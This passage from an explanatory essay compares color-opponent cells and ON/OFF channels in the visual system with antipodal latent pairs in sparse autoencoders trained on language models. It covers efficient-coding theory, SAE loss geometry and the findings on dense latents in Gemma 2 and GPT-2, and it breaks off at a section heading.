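De Valois, Israel Abramov and Gerald Jacobs published a larger survey in 1966. They covered each cell's receptive field with one-second flashes of single-wavelength light and sorted the cells into six types. Red light excited one type and green light inhibited it, while a second type responded in the opposite way. Another two types formed a similar pair for blue and yellow. Of the last two types, one fired more in response to every wavelength and the other fired less. All three axes therefore had cells of both polarities.

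Andrew Derrington, John Krauskopf and Peter Lennie measured the axes more precisely in 1984. They varied the color and brightness of a light around a neutral white and looked for the directions of change that did not affect each cell's firing. The color-opponent cells fell into two groups. One compared L with M cones and received little input from S cones, and the other compared S cones with a combination of L and M. *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* explains that a cell tuned to one of these axes should not respond to light that changes only along the other. *Plasticity in perception* describes a third mechanism, which adds L and M signals and supports sensitivity to brightness. The axes of these three mechanisms are close to those that Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao obtained from natural scenes.

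Opponent cells in the LGN fire at rest and can signal in both directions, so they are closer to a push-pull pair than to a strictly rectified one. The L-versus-M axis has four types of cell rather than a single pair: L-ON, L-OFF, M-ON and M-OFF. L-ON and M-OFF cells both fire more when L activity rises or M activity falls, so they signal the same direction of color change, but white light excites L-ON cells and inhibits M-OFF cells. Merging the four types into one value of L − M would keep the color signal and lose the brightness signal. The brightness signal matters because only these cells are dense enough to support fine spatial detail.

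On the S-cone axis, ON and OFF cells are not exact opposites. S-ON cells usually compare S cones with the sum of L and M. S-OFF cells vary more, and in many of them the M input has the same sign as the S input, with L opposed to both. Light that raises only S activity excites a typical S-ON cell and inhibits such an S-OFF cell, but light that raises only M activity inhibits both. The two groups also come from different types of ganglion cell, and S-OFF cells are less sensitive to contrast.

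The color axes of the LGN are harder to find in the cortex. About 5 to 10% of neurons in V1 respond strongly to changes in color alone, and their preferred colors vary widely, with only a slight bias toward those axes.

### The dispute over Hering's colors

Long before anyone recorded from color-opponent cells, the German physiologist Ewald Hering proposed that the visual system opposes red to green and blue to yellow. He based this on the observation that people see reddish yellows and bluish greens, but not reddish greens or yellowish blues. He considered the four colors elementary, and later researchers called them the unique hues. A unique yellow, for example, looks neither reddish nor greenish.

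For decades most researchers preferred the three-receptor theory to Hering's, partly because it was easier to quantify. Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, quantified Hering's theory with a method called hue cancellation. An observer looks at an orange light and adds green light until no redness remains. The amount of green needed measures how red the orange looked. Researchers found opponent cells in the LGN in 1958 and named them after Hering's pairs.

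Color names such as "blue-yellow" do not fit the opponent cells well. The colors that most strongly excite and inhibit the "blue-yellow" cells are closer to lavender and lime green. Unique red lies near one end of the L-versus-M axis, but the other three unique hues do not lie at the ends of either axis. *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* describes the match between unique hues and cone-opponent axes as only rough. Unique hues also vary from person to person in ways the cones do not explain. The wavelength that looks purely green can differ by up to 70 nanometers between people. The ratio of L to M cones ranges from about 0.4 to more than 10, yet it does not predict which wavelength a person sees as pure yellow.

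Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, tested whether unique yellow is universal. They compared 58 Tsimane' people from the Bolivian Amazon, whose language has no consistent word for yellow, with 21 English speakers. Each participant saw 30 colored chips running from red through orange and yellow to green and picked the one that was least red and least green. English speakers consistently chose chips that most of them would call yellow. The Tsimane' choices covered a much wider range, even among those who also spoke Spanish and had a consistent word for yellow.

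The task depends on the words for red and green, so Conway and colleagues checked whether both groups used them the same way. The most popular "best red" and "best green" chips were the same in the two groups, but 90% of English speakers agreed on the best green, compared with 42% of Tsimane' speakers. Some of the spread in the main task could therefore come from less agreement about what "green" means rather than from how yellow looks.

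A more basic weakness of hue cancellation is that the experimenter chooses the canceling lights. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* (2023) gave the task to artificial networks. With the classical lights, the networks produced human-like opponent curves even when they left the receptor signals unchanged, but the curves differed with other lights. The original results are therefore weak evidence of how the brain combines cone signals.

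In a 2023 review, Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson concluded that Hering's theory is wrong about how colors look and about the brain mechanisms behind them. They accept that cone-opponent cells exist and consider them an efficient way to encode wavelength while preserving fine spatial detail. In their view, color categories come later and reflect what people need to do with colors.

Defenders of Hering's theory had already made two kinds of argument. *From pictures to reality* treats the theory as an abstract account of experience that never depended on particular cells. It points out that widely used color spaces, including CIELAB, derive wholly or partly from the opponent model and describe perceived color differences well. *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* (2013) instead argues that the unique hues have a physiological basis, which it links to the cones'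 sensitivities.

The first defense is stronger, because a red-green coordinate can be useful for describing colors even if no cell measures it. But *From pictures to reality* also counts hue cancellation and the LGN cells as validation, and neither supports Hering's particular pairs. Afterimages, the colors people see after staring at a strong color, were another classic argument for the theory. *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages* (2025) compared them with several models' predictions and found that they do not follow opponent pairs. A mechanism that matches the unique hues could still exist somewhere in the cortex, and *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance* (Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues, 2026) still treats that as an open question.

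An opponent axis can be real even if the names for its two ends are wrong. De Valois and colleagues were right that some cells compare S cones with L and M cones, and that these cells come in two polarities. But the labels "blue" and "yellow" came from a theory about experience, and the experiments could not easily show that they were wrong with the stimuli used. Single-wavelength lights include no purples, so an experimenter who uses only those lights cannot discover that a cell responds most strongly to a purplish light. Researchers who label SAE latents from a limited set of examples run a similar risk.

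The two ends of a color axis can also differ in more than sign. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* cites several studies in which they varied independently. People notice changes toward yellowish lighting more easily than changes toward bluish lighting, and they tend to attribute a bluish tint to the light and a yellowish one to the surface. A single blue-minus-yellow value would describe the tint's color but would not predict this difference in how people interpret it.

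### Color-opponent units in trained networks

Researchers can train an artificial network on images and check whether opponent units appear without anyone designing them. Early studies found units that looked opponent, but the definitions varied. In 2018 Ivet Rafegas and Maria Vanrell called a unit opponent if two roughly opposite hues both excited it strongly. Such a unit may compute something closer to the magnitude |s| than to the signed value s, since it responds similarly to both ends of the axis.

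In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) used a stricter definition from physiology, under which a unit is opponent only if some colors raise its response above a baseline and others lower it below. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The first two layers represented the retina, and the second was a bottleneck of 1 to 32 filters, a rough counterpart of the optic nerve. Up to four more convolutional layers represented the visual cortex, followed by a classifier. Most of the networks learned to sort small color photographs into ten categories. To test a unit, they showed it 360 hues at full saturation and compared each response with the one to a black image.

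When the bottleneck had a single filter, nearly 100% of its units were color opponent, and the share fell as the layer widened. The next layer had fewer opponent units when the bottleneck was narrow. Untrained networks with random weights had no opponent units, so training produced them. Harris and colleagues suggest that a narrow layer forces the network to learn an efficient color code. This fits the decorrelation argument, but they did not measure correlations between the units.

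The test detects only opponent units that signal both directions around a baseline, so it misses rectified opponent pairs. The networks used ReLU, which means a unit's output can fall below its response to black only if that response is greater than zero. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(G − R) from the green and red values of a pixel and another computes ReLU(R − G). Both give zero for black and never go lower, so the test would classify both as non-opponent, although together they encode the exact value of G − R. Some of the drop in opponency after the bottleneck could therefore reflect a switch to rectified pairs rather than a loss of opponent coding.

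The main color-opponent axis ran between green and magenta. In deep networks with narrow bottlenecks, magenta excited the units on this axis and green inhibited them. Units with the opposite polarity appeared only in other designs, whereas both polarities are common in the LGN. The narrow layers, with one to four filters, may have had too few for pairs of units with opposite polarities, and may instead have used a baseline to represent both signs in one unit.

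The colors at the ends of the axis depended on the input format as well as the images. Green and magenta are extremes of the RGB format, which stores each pixel as red, green and blue values. When Harris and colleagues rotated every hue by 90 degrees before training, the most common preferences moved to the nearest RGB extremes. With images in the CIELAB format, which already has opponent axes, most units responded most strongly to green or blue. In wider networks, some units were excited by orange-red or cyan-blue instead. The orange-red preference also moved by exactly 90 degrees when the hues were rotated, so it came from the images rather than the format.

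Color opponency also depends on color being used consistently across images. Randomly shuffling the three color channels of the training images removed most of it but left units that responded oppositely to different patterns of light and dark. Networks trained to read house numbers, a task in which color matters little, developed fewer color-opponent units.

The pattern across layers was less robust. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, opponency fell quickly as the bottleneck widened, but these networks reached only 5 to 20% accuracy and may have learned too little to be informative. Networks that sorted scenes into six categories reached up to 80% accuracy and had many opponent units in the bottleneck, but opponency dropped in the next layer only when the bottleneck had a single filter.

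By 2023, researchers had turned from finding opponent units to asking what such networks can teach us about human vision. In *A deep new look at color*, de Vries, Flachot and colleagues (2023) defended the networks as models of color perception. They argued that critics misrepresented the field and blamed networks for shortcomings that researchers were already fixing. That same year, researchers also used networks as stand-in observers for hue cancellation. The opponent curves depended on the chosen lights and not on how the network represented color, which is a reason for caution about any test that fixes the two ends of an axis in advance.

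## Theory: when splitting a variable into two opposed channels pays

ON and OFF cells split a signal between two channels, but canal fibers and many color-opponent cells carry both signs in one unit by firing above or below a baseline. Theorists have tried to work out when each arrangement is better by treating the code as an optimization problem. They specify what information the units must convey and how heavily to penalize activity, then calculate which code conveys that information with the lowest penalty.

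### An ON and an OFF cell against two ON cells

Two cells can convey more than one whatever their signs, so a fair test of opponent coding compares an opponent pair with a same-sign pair. Gjorgjieva, Sompolinsky and Meister (2014), in *Benefits of pathway splitting in sensory coding*, compared a model with one ON and one OFF cell to a model with two ON cells. Each cell has only two firing rates, zero and a maximum. An ON cell fires when the stimulus s is above its threshold, and an OFF cell fires when s is below it. A later stage counts the spikes in a window of 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the count varies randomly around its average. The thresholds are set to maximize mutual information, which measures in bits how much the spike counts reduce uncertainty about s.

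If the maximum rate is so high that an active cell always produces at least one spike, two thresholds divide the stimuli into three distinguishable groups. The information is highest when the groups are equally common, at log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits. In the ON-OFF pair, the OFF cell fires for the lowest third of stimuli, the ON cell fires for the highest third, and neither fires for the middle third. Two ON cells can distinguish the same three groups, but one must fire for the upper two thirds and the other for the upper third. Their active time adds up to 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, compared with 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 for the ON-OFF pair, so they use 50% more spikes.

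At lower maximum rates, an active cell sometimes produces no spike by chance. Two ON cells then do best with their thresholds close together, because both respond to the same high stimuli and one may spike when the other doesn't. The ON-OFF pair covers both ends of the range but has only one cell at each end. Gjorgjieva and colleagues found that these effects cancel exactly, so the two pairs convey the same information at every maximum rate, although the ON-OFF pair uses fewer spikes. They had no intuitive explanation for the exact cancellation.

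They also tried a cell with a U-shaped response, which fires for very low and very high stimuli and is silent in between. Like a complex cell in V1, it signals roughly the size of s, and an ON cell paired with it can supply the sign. Without noise, the three pairs compare as follows. An activity of 1 means one cell firing at its maximum rate all the time.

| Pair | Groups distinguished | Information (bits) | Average activity | Bits per unit of activity |
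|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON and OFF | 3 | 1.58 | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| ON and ON | 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 1.6 |
| U-shaped and ON | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The opponent pair is therefore the cheapest per bit, though it does not convey the most information.

If the total number of spikes is fixed instead, and each cell can have its own maximum rate, the ON-OFF pair conveys up to about 15% more information than two ON cells. The advantage is largest when the total is moderate and nearly disappears when it is very small or very large. With response curves and noise taken from real ganglion cells, and average firing held at recorded levels, the ON-OFF pair conveyed 1.3 times as much information as two ON cells for salamander cells and 1.4 times as much for macaque cells.

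Recordings from the retina are decent evidence that the limit on average firing matters more there than the limit on maximum rate, and so that the saving in spikes is important. Salamander ganglion cells start firing at about 2 standard deviations from the middle of the stimulus range, and the model with limited average firing also gives 2. For macaques, the recorded value is 1.3 and the model gives 1.1 to 1.9. When only the maximum rate was limited, the model's thresholds were 0.5 or less, and its salamander cells fired 12 to 32 times per second instead of the recorded 1.1.

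The saving grows when large values are rare. Suppose s is near zero 98% of the time, jumps up 1% of the time and jumps down 1% of the time. The two cells in an ON-OFF pair are active for a total of 2% of the time. For two ON cells to signal the same three outcomes, one must fire for the upward jumps and the other for everything except the downward jumps. Their active times add up to 1% + 99% = 100%, which is 50 times the ON-OFF total. Gjorgjieva and colleagues report that the saving can grow by orders of magnitude for stimuli that are rare but large in both directions.

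### Larger populations

*Functional diversity among sensory neurons from efficient coding principles* extends the equal-information result to any number of cells. In the proof, the ON cells are read first. If one fires, s must lie in the ON range, and the OFF cells add no information. If none fires, the remaining cells can add information, and the most they can add is the same whether they are ON or OFF. All mixtures of ON and OFF cells therefore convey the same information when their thresholds are optimal. Without noise, N cells distinguish N + 1 equally common groups of s values.

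The mixtures differ in how many spikes they use. For a large population with little noise, if α is the fraction of OFF cells, the average activity per cell as a share of the maximum is

(α² + (1 − α)²) / 2.

This is 1/2 for a population of ON cells alone and 1/4 for an equal split, so the saving grows from a third with two cells to a half with many. But the minimum is shallow. By this formula, the estimated human ratio of 1.7 OFF parasol cells to one ON cell would give a value only 7% higher than an equal split, so unequal numbers are weak evidence against the theory. The saving also shrinks as noise increases, and is close to zero for every mixture when the whole population fires only a few spikes per window.

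In *Efficient population coding of sensory stimuli* (2023), Shao, Meister and Gjorgjieva removed two simplifications by letting spike counts follow nearly any noise distribution and letting cells have more than two firing rates. The information still did not depend on the mix of ON and OFF cells, and an equal split still used the fewest spikes. The best response curves rose in steps instead of smoothly, because distinct levels are easier to tell apart through noise, and they had more steps when the maximum rate was higher. When cells had different maximum rates, the arrangement that used the fewest spikes made the cells with the highest maximum rates respond least often.

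The model still makes several assumptions. The stimulus is a single number that stays constant during the window, whereas a retina encodes patterns in space and time. The cells' response ranges do not overlap, and the OFF ranges lie below the ON ranges. Noise is independent between cells, so the model leaves out the shared fluctuations that subtraction removes. Shao and colleagues also assume that a cell is silent outside its range, so the theory compares different mixtures of rectified cells with each other but not with a push-pull pair.

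The result also depends on how the code is judged. If a later stage estimates s from a weighted sum of spike counts and the goal is to minimize squared error, the best mixture depends on the noise and on whether the stimulus distribution is lopsided. *How Do Efficient Coding Strategies Depend on Origins of Noise* attributes some of the apparent disagreements between such studies to their different assumptions about noise and response curves.

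### When one channel is enough

These models fix the number of cells in advance, so they cannot show when a single channel would do. Dorrell and colleagues leave the number of channels open. Their model has a variable I, units with firing rates z₁, z₂ and so on, and a readout with weights w₁, w₂ and so on plus a constant b. The problem is to minimize

average of (z₁² + z₂² + …) + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …)

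subject to

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b = I, with every z ≥ 0.

The first term penalizes firing. The second penalizes strong connections, with weight λ. There is no noise, and the readout must recover I exactly.

In the best solution, the units have at most two kinds of response. ON units respond in proportion to I − b when I is above the constant b, and OFF units respond in proportion to b − I when I is below it. If b equals the lowest value of I, OFF units would never respond, so the solution has only ON units.

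To see when that happens, take a variable whose minimum is 0. A single channel with z = aI needs a readout weight of 1/a, so it costs a²⟨I²⟩ + λ/a², where the angle brackets denote an average. The best choice of a brings this down to 2√(λ⟨I²⟩). Now raise b slightly above 0. The ON channel has less to carry, which saves approximately

2√λ · b⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩.

However, an OFF channel must now fire every time I is 0, which costs

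2√λ · b√Prob(I = 0).

Comparing the two and squaring gives the rule. One channel is best when

Prob(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩,

and two are better when the probability is below that threshold. Because the problem is convex, meaning that it has no false minima, checking a small change in b is enough to settle the question.

As an example, let I be 0 with probability p and otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its mean is (1 − p)/2 and its mean square is (1 − p)/3, so the threshold is

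⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩ = 3(1 − p)/4.

One channel is best when p > 3(1 − p)/4, or p > 3/7 (about 43%). When p = 0, I is never stuck at 0, and the best code has two channels that meet at 1/2, with a cost 29% lower than a single channel's. As p rises, the meeting point moves down and the OFF channel covers less, until it disappears at p = 3/7.

This variable is never negative, but splitting it into two channels can still reduce the firing needed to encode it. The reduction comes from having the channels meet in the middle of the data, so that both firing rates can stay low. If they met at zero, the OFF channel would never fire and the split would gain nothing. Opposed channels therefore do not imply that the variable has a natural zero between them.

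Dorrell and colleagues conclude that sparsity favors a single channel, whereas Gjorgjieva and colleagues found earlier that an ON-OFF pair helps most when large values are rare. The two results concern different kinds of sparsity. A variable needs one channel if it is usually at its minimum, and two if it is usually in the middle with rare values on both sides. Suppose a variable is 0 for 90% of the time, −1 for 5% and +1 for 5%. Adding 1 to every value moves the minimum to 0 without changing the number of channels needed. The mean is then 1 and the mean square is 1.1, so the rule's threshold is 0.91. The variable is at its minimum only 5% of the time, far below the threshold, so two channels are better.

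Dorrell and colleagues use the rule to explain why the retina splits signals into ON and OFF channels, while cortical cells often respond to a feature's presence without partner cells that respond to its absence. The explanation is plausible, but they tested the threshold only in simulations and did not measure how often real neural variables are at their minimum. The convexity argument also requires more units than data points. They describe one step of the derivation as slightly non-rigorous, although the simulations agree with its result.

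### The same question for sparse autoencoders

An SAE minimizes a different loss. In a common version, the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations, rather than the sum of their squares, and the decoder directions have a fixed length. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) applies related mathematics to this problem, including the case where the data lie along a single line.

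On a line, a decoder direction can only point up or down. The decoder bias supplies an offset b, one latent can represent values above b, and another can represent values below it. If the penalty is weak, the reconstruction is almost exact, so the total activation for a data point x is |x − b|. The best offset minimizes the average distance to the data, so it is the median. Moving the offset up a little brings it closer to every point above it and further from every point below it, and these changes cancel when equal numbers of points lie on each side. Each side of the median that holds any data needs its own latent.

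Three small data sets show the consequences. The last column gives the total activation if a single latent represented every value, with the offset set to the lowest one.

| Data | Median | Latent for values above | Latent for values below | Total activation | With one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 4, 6 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 4, 6 | not needed | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 3, 4, 6 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 3 | 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 13 |
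| −5, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 25 |

One SAE latent is enough when at least half the data sit at one extreme. The values 0, 0, 3, 4, 6 need two latents, although none is negative, because fewer than half of them are at the minimum. The values −5, 0, 0, 0, 5 also need two, although most are zero, because zero is in the middle of the range. For the variable that is 0 with probability p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, the threshold for p is therefore 1/2 in the SAE, compared with 3/7 in the neural model. If p were 0.45, the neural model would use one channel and the SAE would use two latents.

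The median also limits each latent to firing on at most half the data, since no more than half can lie on either side of it. Dorrell connects this limit with the dense latents that Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found in Gemma 2, which form antipodal pairs and are active on 10 to 50% of tokens.

This match is suggestive, but the SAEs used JumpReLU or TopK, and the theory covers neither. TopK limits how many latents are active but doesn't penalize how strongly they fire, which can change which encoding is best. For the values 0, 0, 3, 4, 6, an offset of 0 needs one latent that is active three times, while an offset of 3 needs two latents that are active a total of four times. A penalty on the count would therefore favor the single latent, which would be active on 60% of the data. The 50% ceiling follows from a penalty on total activation and may not hold for other kinds of SAE.

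A stronger penalty adds a dead zone. Dorrell shows that with a penalty of strength λ, points within λ of the offset activate no latent, and every other activation shrinks by λ. With λ = 1, the best offset for the values 0, 0, 3, 4, 6 is still 3. The latent for values below the offset gives 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and the latent for values above it gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, so the SAE no longer distinguishes 3 from 4.

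The theory shows that two latents are enough, but not that an SAE will learn exactly two. Several latents could share the points on one side with the same total loss, for example with one responding to 4 and another to 6. When Dorrell trained ten latents on a single variable, only two ended up active, and the theory does not explain why training led to that solution.

With more than one dimension, an SAE is less certain to represent a signed variable as an opponent pair. The best offset becomes the geometric median, the point with the smallest average distance to all the data, and a wide enough SAE has a latent for every ray from that point on which data lie. Dorrell tested cross-shaped data, which two signed variables produce if only one is nonzero at a time. The SAE used four of its 30 latents, one for each arm, so each variable had an antipodal pair. If both variables could be nonzero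 together, the data would also lie along many diagonal rays. A very wide SAE would then do best with separate latents for particular combinations of the two variables, and the model could contain a signed axis that doesn't appear as a pair of latents.

Real SAEs are some way from that limit, but there is evidence that they come close to a local optimum. The same theory implies that, for any two latents whose decoder directions have cosine similarity c, each latent's highest activation while the other is inactive must be at least (1 − c) times its average activation. For an antipodal pair (c = −1), this peak must be at least twice the average. A latent that has the same activation whenever it fires meets this condition only if it is active at most half the time, which is the same limit the median gives.

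Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. On text like the training data, none of the about 14 million ordered pairs formed by 3,700 frequently active latents violated it. The test is lenient, because a single token can be enough to satisfy the condition, but violations did appear on computer code and on French and German text. Passing shows only that the SAE is well fitted to its data, not why the data have the shape they do.

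### Two unrelated features in one dimension

Opposite directions can also come from the model that the SAE is trying to describe. In a model that uses superposition, some feature directions have to overlap, and pointing two of them opposite ways is one of the cheapest arrangements. Elhage and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), with small networks trained to compress a list of features and rebuild it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the network in compact form:

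h = Wx
output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the vector of feature strengths, which are zero or positive, and h is a shorter vector. The same weights W compress the features and rebuild them, and b contains an adjustable constant for each feature. Training minimizes the squared error.

The smallest case has two features, A and B, and one dimension. Suppose each is either absent (0) or present (1), A points up and B points down, and b is zero. Then h = A − B, and the network estimates A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h).

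| Features present | h | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The network makes errors only when both features are present, because they cancel and it treats them as absent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works out when sharing the dimension is worthwhile. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, both are present with probability p² and the average error is 2p². A network that gave the whole dimension to A and always estimated B as 0 would have an average error of p, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error by a factor of ten, from 0.05 to 0.005. This comparison is slightly biased toward sharing, since the other network could estimate B as p instead of 0. Its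 error would then be p(1 − p), and sharing would be better only when p is below 1/3.

Rectification is essential here because without it, the estimate of A would go negative whenever B was present. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the best readout without rectification can explain only half of the variance in the two features, however rare they are. With ReLU, the explained share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as the features become rarer. Rectified units here recover two quantities from one signed number, which is the reverse of splitting a signed variable into two channels.

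Elhage and colleagues found the same arrangement in networks with more dimensions. In one experiment, they trained networks to store 20 features of decreasing importance in five dimensions. When features were often active, the networks gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks first stored extra features in antipodal pairs, then used other arrangements that fit even more. Antipodal pairs are therefore typical of moderate crowding and may not appear when crowding is extreme.

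It is uncertain how often this happens in language models. The toy features are independent and never negative, and the toy network only has to reconstruct them. Language models also have many more dimensions. Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Unrelated features would almost never point in exactly opposite directions by chance, so training would have to arrange them that way. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports similar results for networks with more features and dimensions, so training might do this in language models too, but those networks were still much simpler than a language model.

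### Three causes of an antipodal pair

Together, these models give three reasons why an SAE might learn two latents with opposite decoder directions. The network may contain a signed variable, with data on both sides of a meaningful reference value. It may contain a one-sided variable that is common enough for the best offset to fall in the middle of its range. Or it may have packed two unrelated features into one dimension. Subtracting one latent's activation from the other's gives a different result in each case, shown here for ideal data on a line and a weak penalty.

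| Cause | Made-up example | When both latents are silent | First activation minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed variable | Pressure too high or too low | Pressure is at its reference value | The signed value |
| Common one-sided variable | How formal a text is, from 0 upward | The text has median formality | Formality minus its median |
| Two unrelated features | Mentions of chess and of rainfall | Neither is present, or both are equally strong | Strength of chess minus strength of rainfall |

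For the one-sided variable, the difference still tracks a real quantity, but its zero depends on the training data. Legal documents would have a higher median formality than chat messages, so the same text could activate the "formal" latent in an SAE trained on chat messages and the "informal" latent in one trained on legal documents. For the unrelated features, the difference combines two separate quantities. Merging the latents would discard their separate labels, although in this ideal case the model had already lost the distinction between neither feature being present and both being present.

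The geometry of the pair cannot show which cause is responsible. The values −5, 0, 0, 0, 5 could be pressure readings, or they could come from a text that mentions rainfall once and chess once. An SAE would learn the same two latents in both cases. Telling the causes apart requires evidence from outside that direction, such as the texts that activate each latent or the effect of each on the model's output.

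The causes can also overlap. When two features share a dimension, the error depends on how often both are present, and opposites such as "too hot" and "too cold" almost never are. If a model learned them as two separate features, placing them in opposite directions would cause the least error of any pairing. The result would look exactly like a signed temperature axis, even if the later layers that use "too hot" had no connection with those that use "too cold".

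## Opposite pairs observed in trained networks

Researchers noticed opposite pairs in image networks years before they found them in language models. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, passes each filter's output through ReLU. In *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016) compared each AlexNet filter with the others in its layer and picked the one that was most nearly its opposite. In the first layer, nearly every filter had a close opposite, with positive weights where the other had negative ones. Random filters had no such partners, and the pairing faded over the next four layers.

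Shang and colleagues suspected that the network had to learn each pattern twice because ReLU discards negative results. They designed an activation function called CReLU, which outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so that one filter produces an opponent pair. When classifying small photographs into 100 categories, a network with CReLU and half as many parameters had an average error of 36.2%, compared with 38.5% for the original. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU in the first four layers worked better than replacing it everywhere, which fits the pairs being less common in deeper layers. With CReLU in those four layers, opposite filters were no more common than among random filters. Since the pairing disappeared once a single filter could pass on both signs, rectification had caused it.

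Later layers treated brightening and darkening of the same pattern as partly separate inputs, even though each pair came from one signed number. The weights leaving the two halves would have been exact negatives if later layers had simply subtracted one half from the other to use only the signed value, and identical if they had used only its size. Shang and colleagues measured average correlations between these weights of 0.13 to 0.46 across seven layers, far from either extreme and only somewhat higher than the 0.08 to 0.17 for unmatched filters.

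There is less evidence on single neurons in language models. Researchers found "position neurons" in GPT-2, whose activity depends on how far a token is from the start of the text, and "entropy neurons", which adjust how confident a model's predictions are. Finding such a neuron does not show whether another neuron carries the opposite sign. The gated neurons of newer models may not need an opposite partner.

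### Dense latents and their partners

SAEs provide much more evidence of pairs. Their training favors latents that fire rarely, but trained SAEs usually include some dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) reported that these latents typically come in nearly opposite pairs. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* described the same pattern.

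The fullest study is by Sun and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. They examined Gemma Scope's public SAEs for the residual stream at every layer, which use JumpReLU and have about 16,000 latents each. They also trained TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 to check that the pattern did not depend on one SAE design.

Dense latents are a small fraction of each SAE's latents but account for a large part of its activity. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, the reported percentages imply that roughly 105 latents, or 0.6% of the total, are dense. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so more than ten of the latents active on an average token are dense.

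To measure pairing, Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

s_i = the largest value, over all other latents j, of cos(enc_i, enc_j) × cos(dec_i, dec_j).

Here enc and dec are the encoder and decoder directions, and cos is the cosine similarity. If a latent's closest opposite has an encoder cosine of −0.95 and a decoder cosine of −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two near-copies with cosines of +0.95 and +0.98 would also score 0.93, so the team checked for them and found that scores approached 1 only when both cosines were close to −1.

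The score rose steeply with how often a latent fired. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, which requires both cosines to be below −0.9. The trend held in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, in both models and across the layers tested. An SAE therefore seems to use two latents to represent one line in the residual stream, as the theory predicts for a variable that is rarely at its lowest value.

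According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token. This sounds like further evidence that they carry opposite values, but it mostly follows from their geometry. Suppose their encoder directions are exact opposites, and let u be the residual stream's component along the first one. With encoder biases b₁ and b₂ and thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, the latents fire when

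u + b₁ > θ₁ and −u + b₂ > θ₂.

Adding the two conditions removes u, so both latents can fire together only if b₁ + b₂ is greater than θ₁ + θ₂. Otherwise, they never fire together, even if they represent unrelated concepts. Joint activity of ON and OFF cells can reveal a second quantity, but joint activity of two exactly antipodal latents cannot, because both respond to the same component of the residual stream.

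### What comes from the model and what from the SAE

Dense latents could come from SAE training rather than from anything in the language model. Sun and colleagues tested this in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They found the subspace that an SAE's dense latents span, which contains every direction that combinations of those latents can produce. They set the model's activations to zero within that subspace and trained a new SAE on what remained. If training tended to produce dense latents from any data, the new SAE should have had them too.

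When the team removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, a third SAE still learned many dense ones. The results were similar for SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The two latents in an opposite pair lie on the same line, so the dense set probably spanned fewer dimensions than the ordinary set, yet removing it had the larger effect. Longer training did not remove dense latents, whose number leveled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

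This is good evidence that the residual stream contains a dense component, but it does not show that the model divides that component into opposite halves. Removing a line from the activations removes whatever lies on it, however many latents the SAE had used to cover it.

Dorrell reports that in a different control, Sun and colleagues allowed an SAE's latents to take negative as well as positive values, and the antipodal pairs disappeared. Dorrell concludes that the SAE's objective causes the pairs. The result closely matches what happened in image networks with CReLU. Together, the two controls suggest that the model contains a dense line, which the SAE splits in two because its latents cannot be negative.

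The line that a pair of opposite latents lies along may also depend partly on the SAE. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different dense latents that spanned the same subspace. Suppose the model stores two signed quantities, p and q, on perpendicular axes. One SAE could learn a pair for p and a pair for q, while another could learn a pair for p + q and a pair for p − q, and both could reconstruct every combination of p and q. The decorrelation argument in color vision also left the choice of axes open.

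Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their dense latents may span the model's true dense features without aligning with them. Subtracting one latent in an opposite pair from the other would then give a valid coordinate, but that coordinate could mix two quantities. Some of their latents may be such mixtures, since those that tracked distance from the last period also tended to track distance from the last line break. Periods and line breaks often occur together, so it is hard to tell whether a latent tracks sentences, paragraphs, or a blend of the two.

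### What the pairs track

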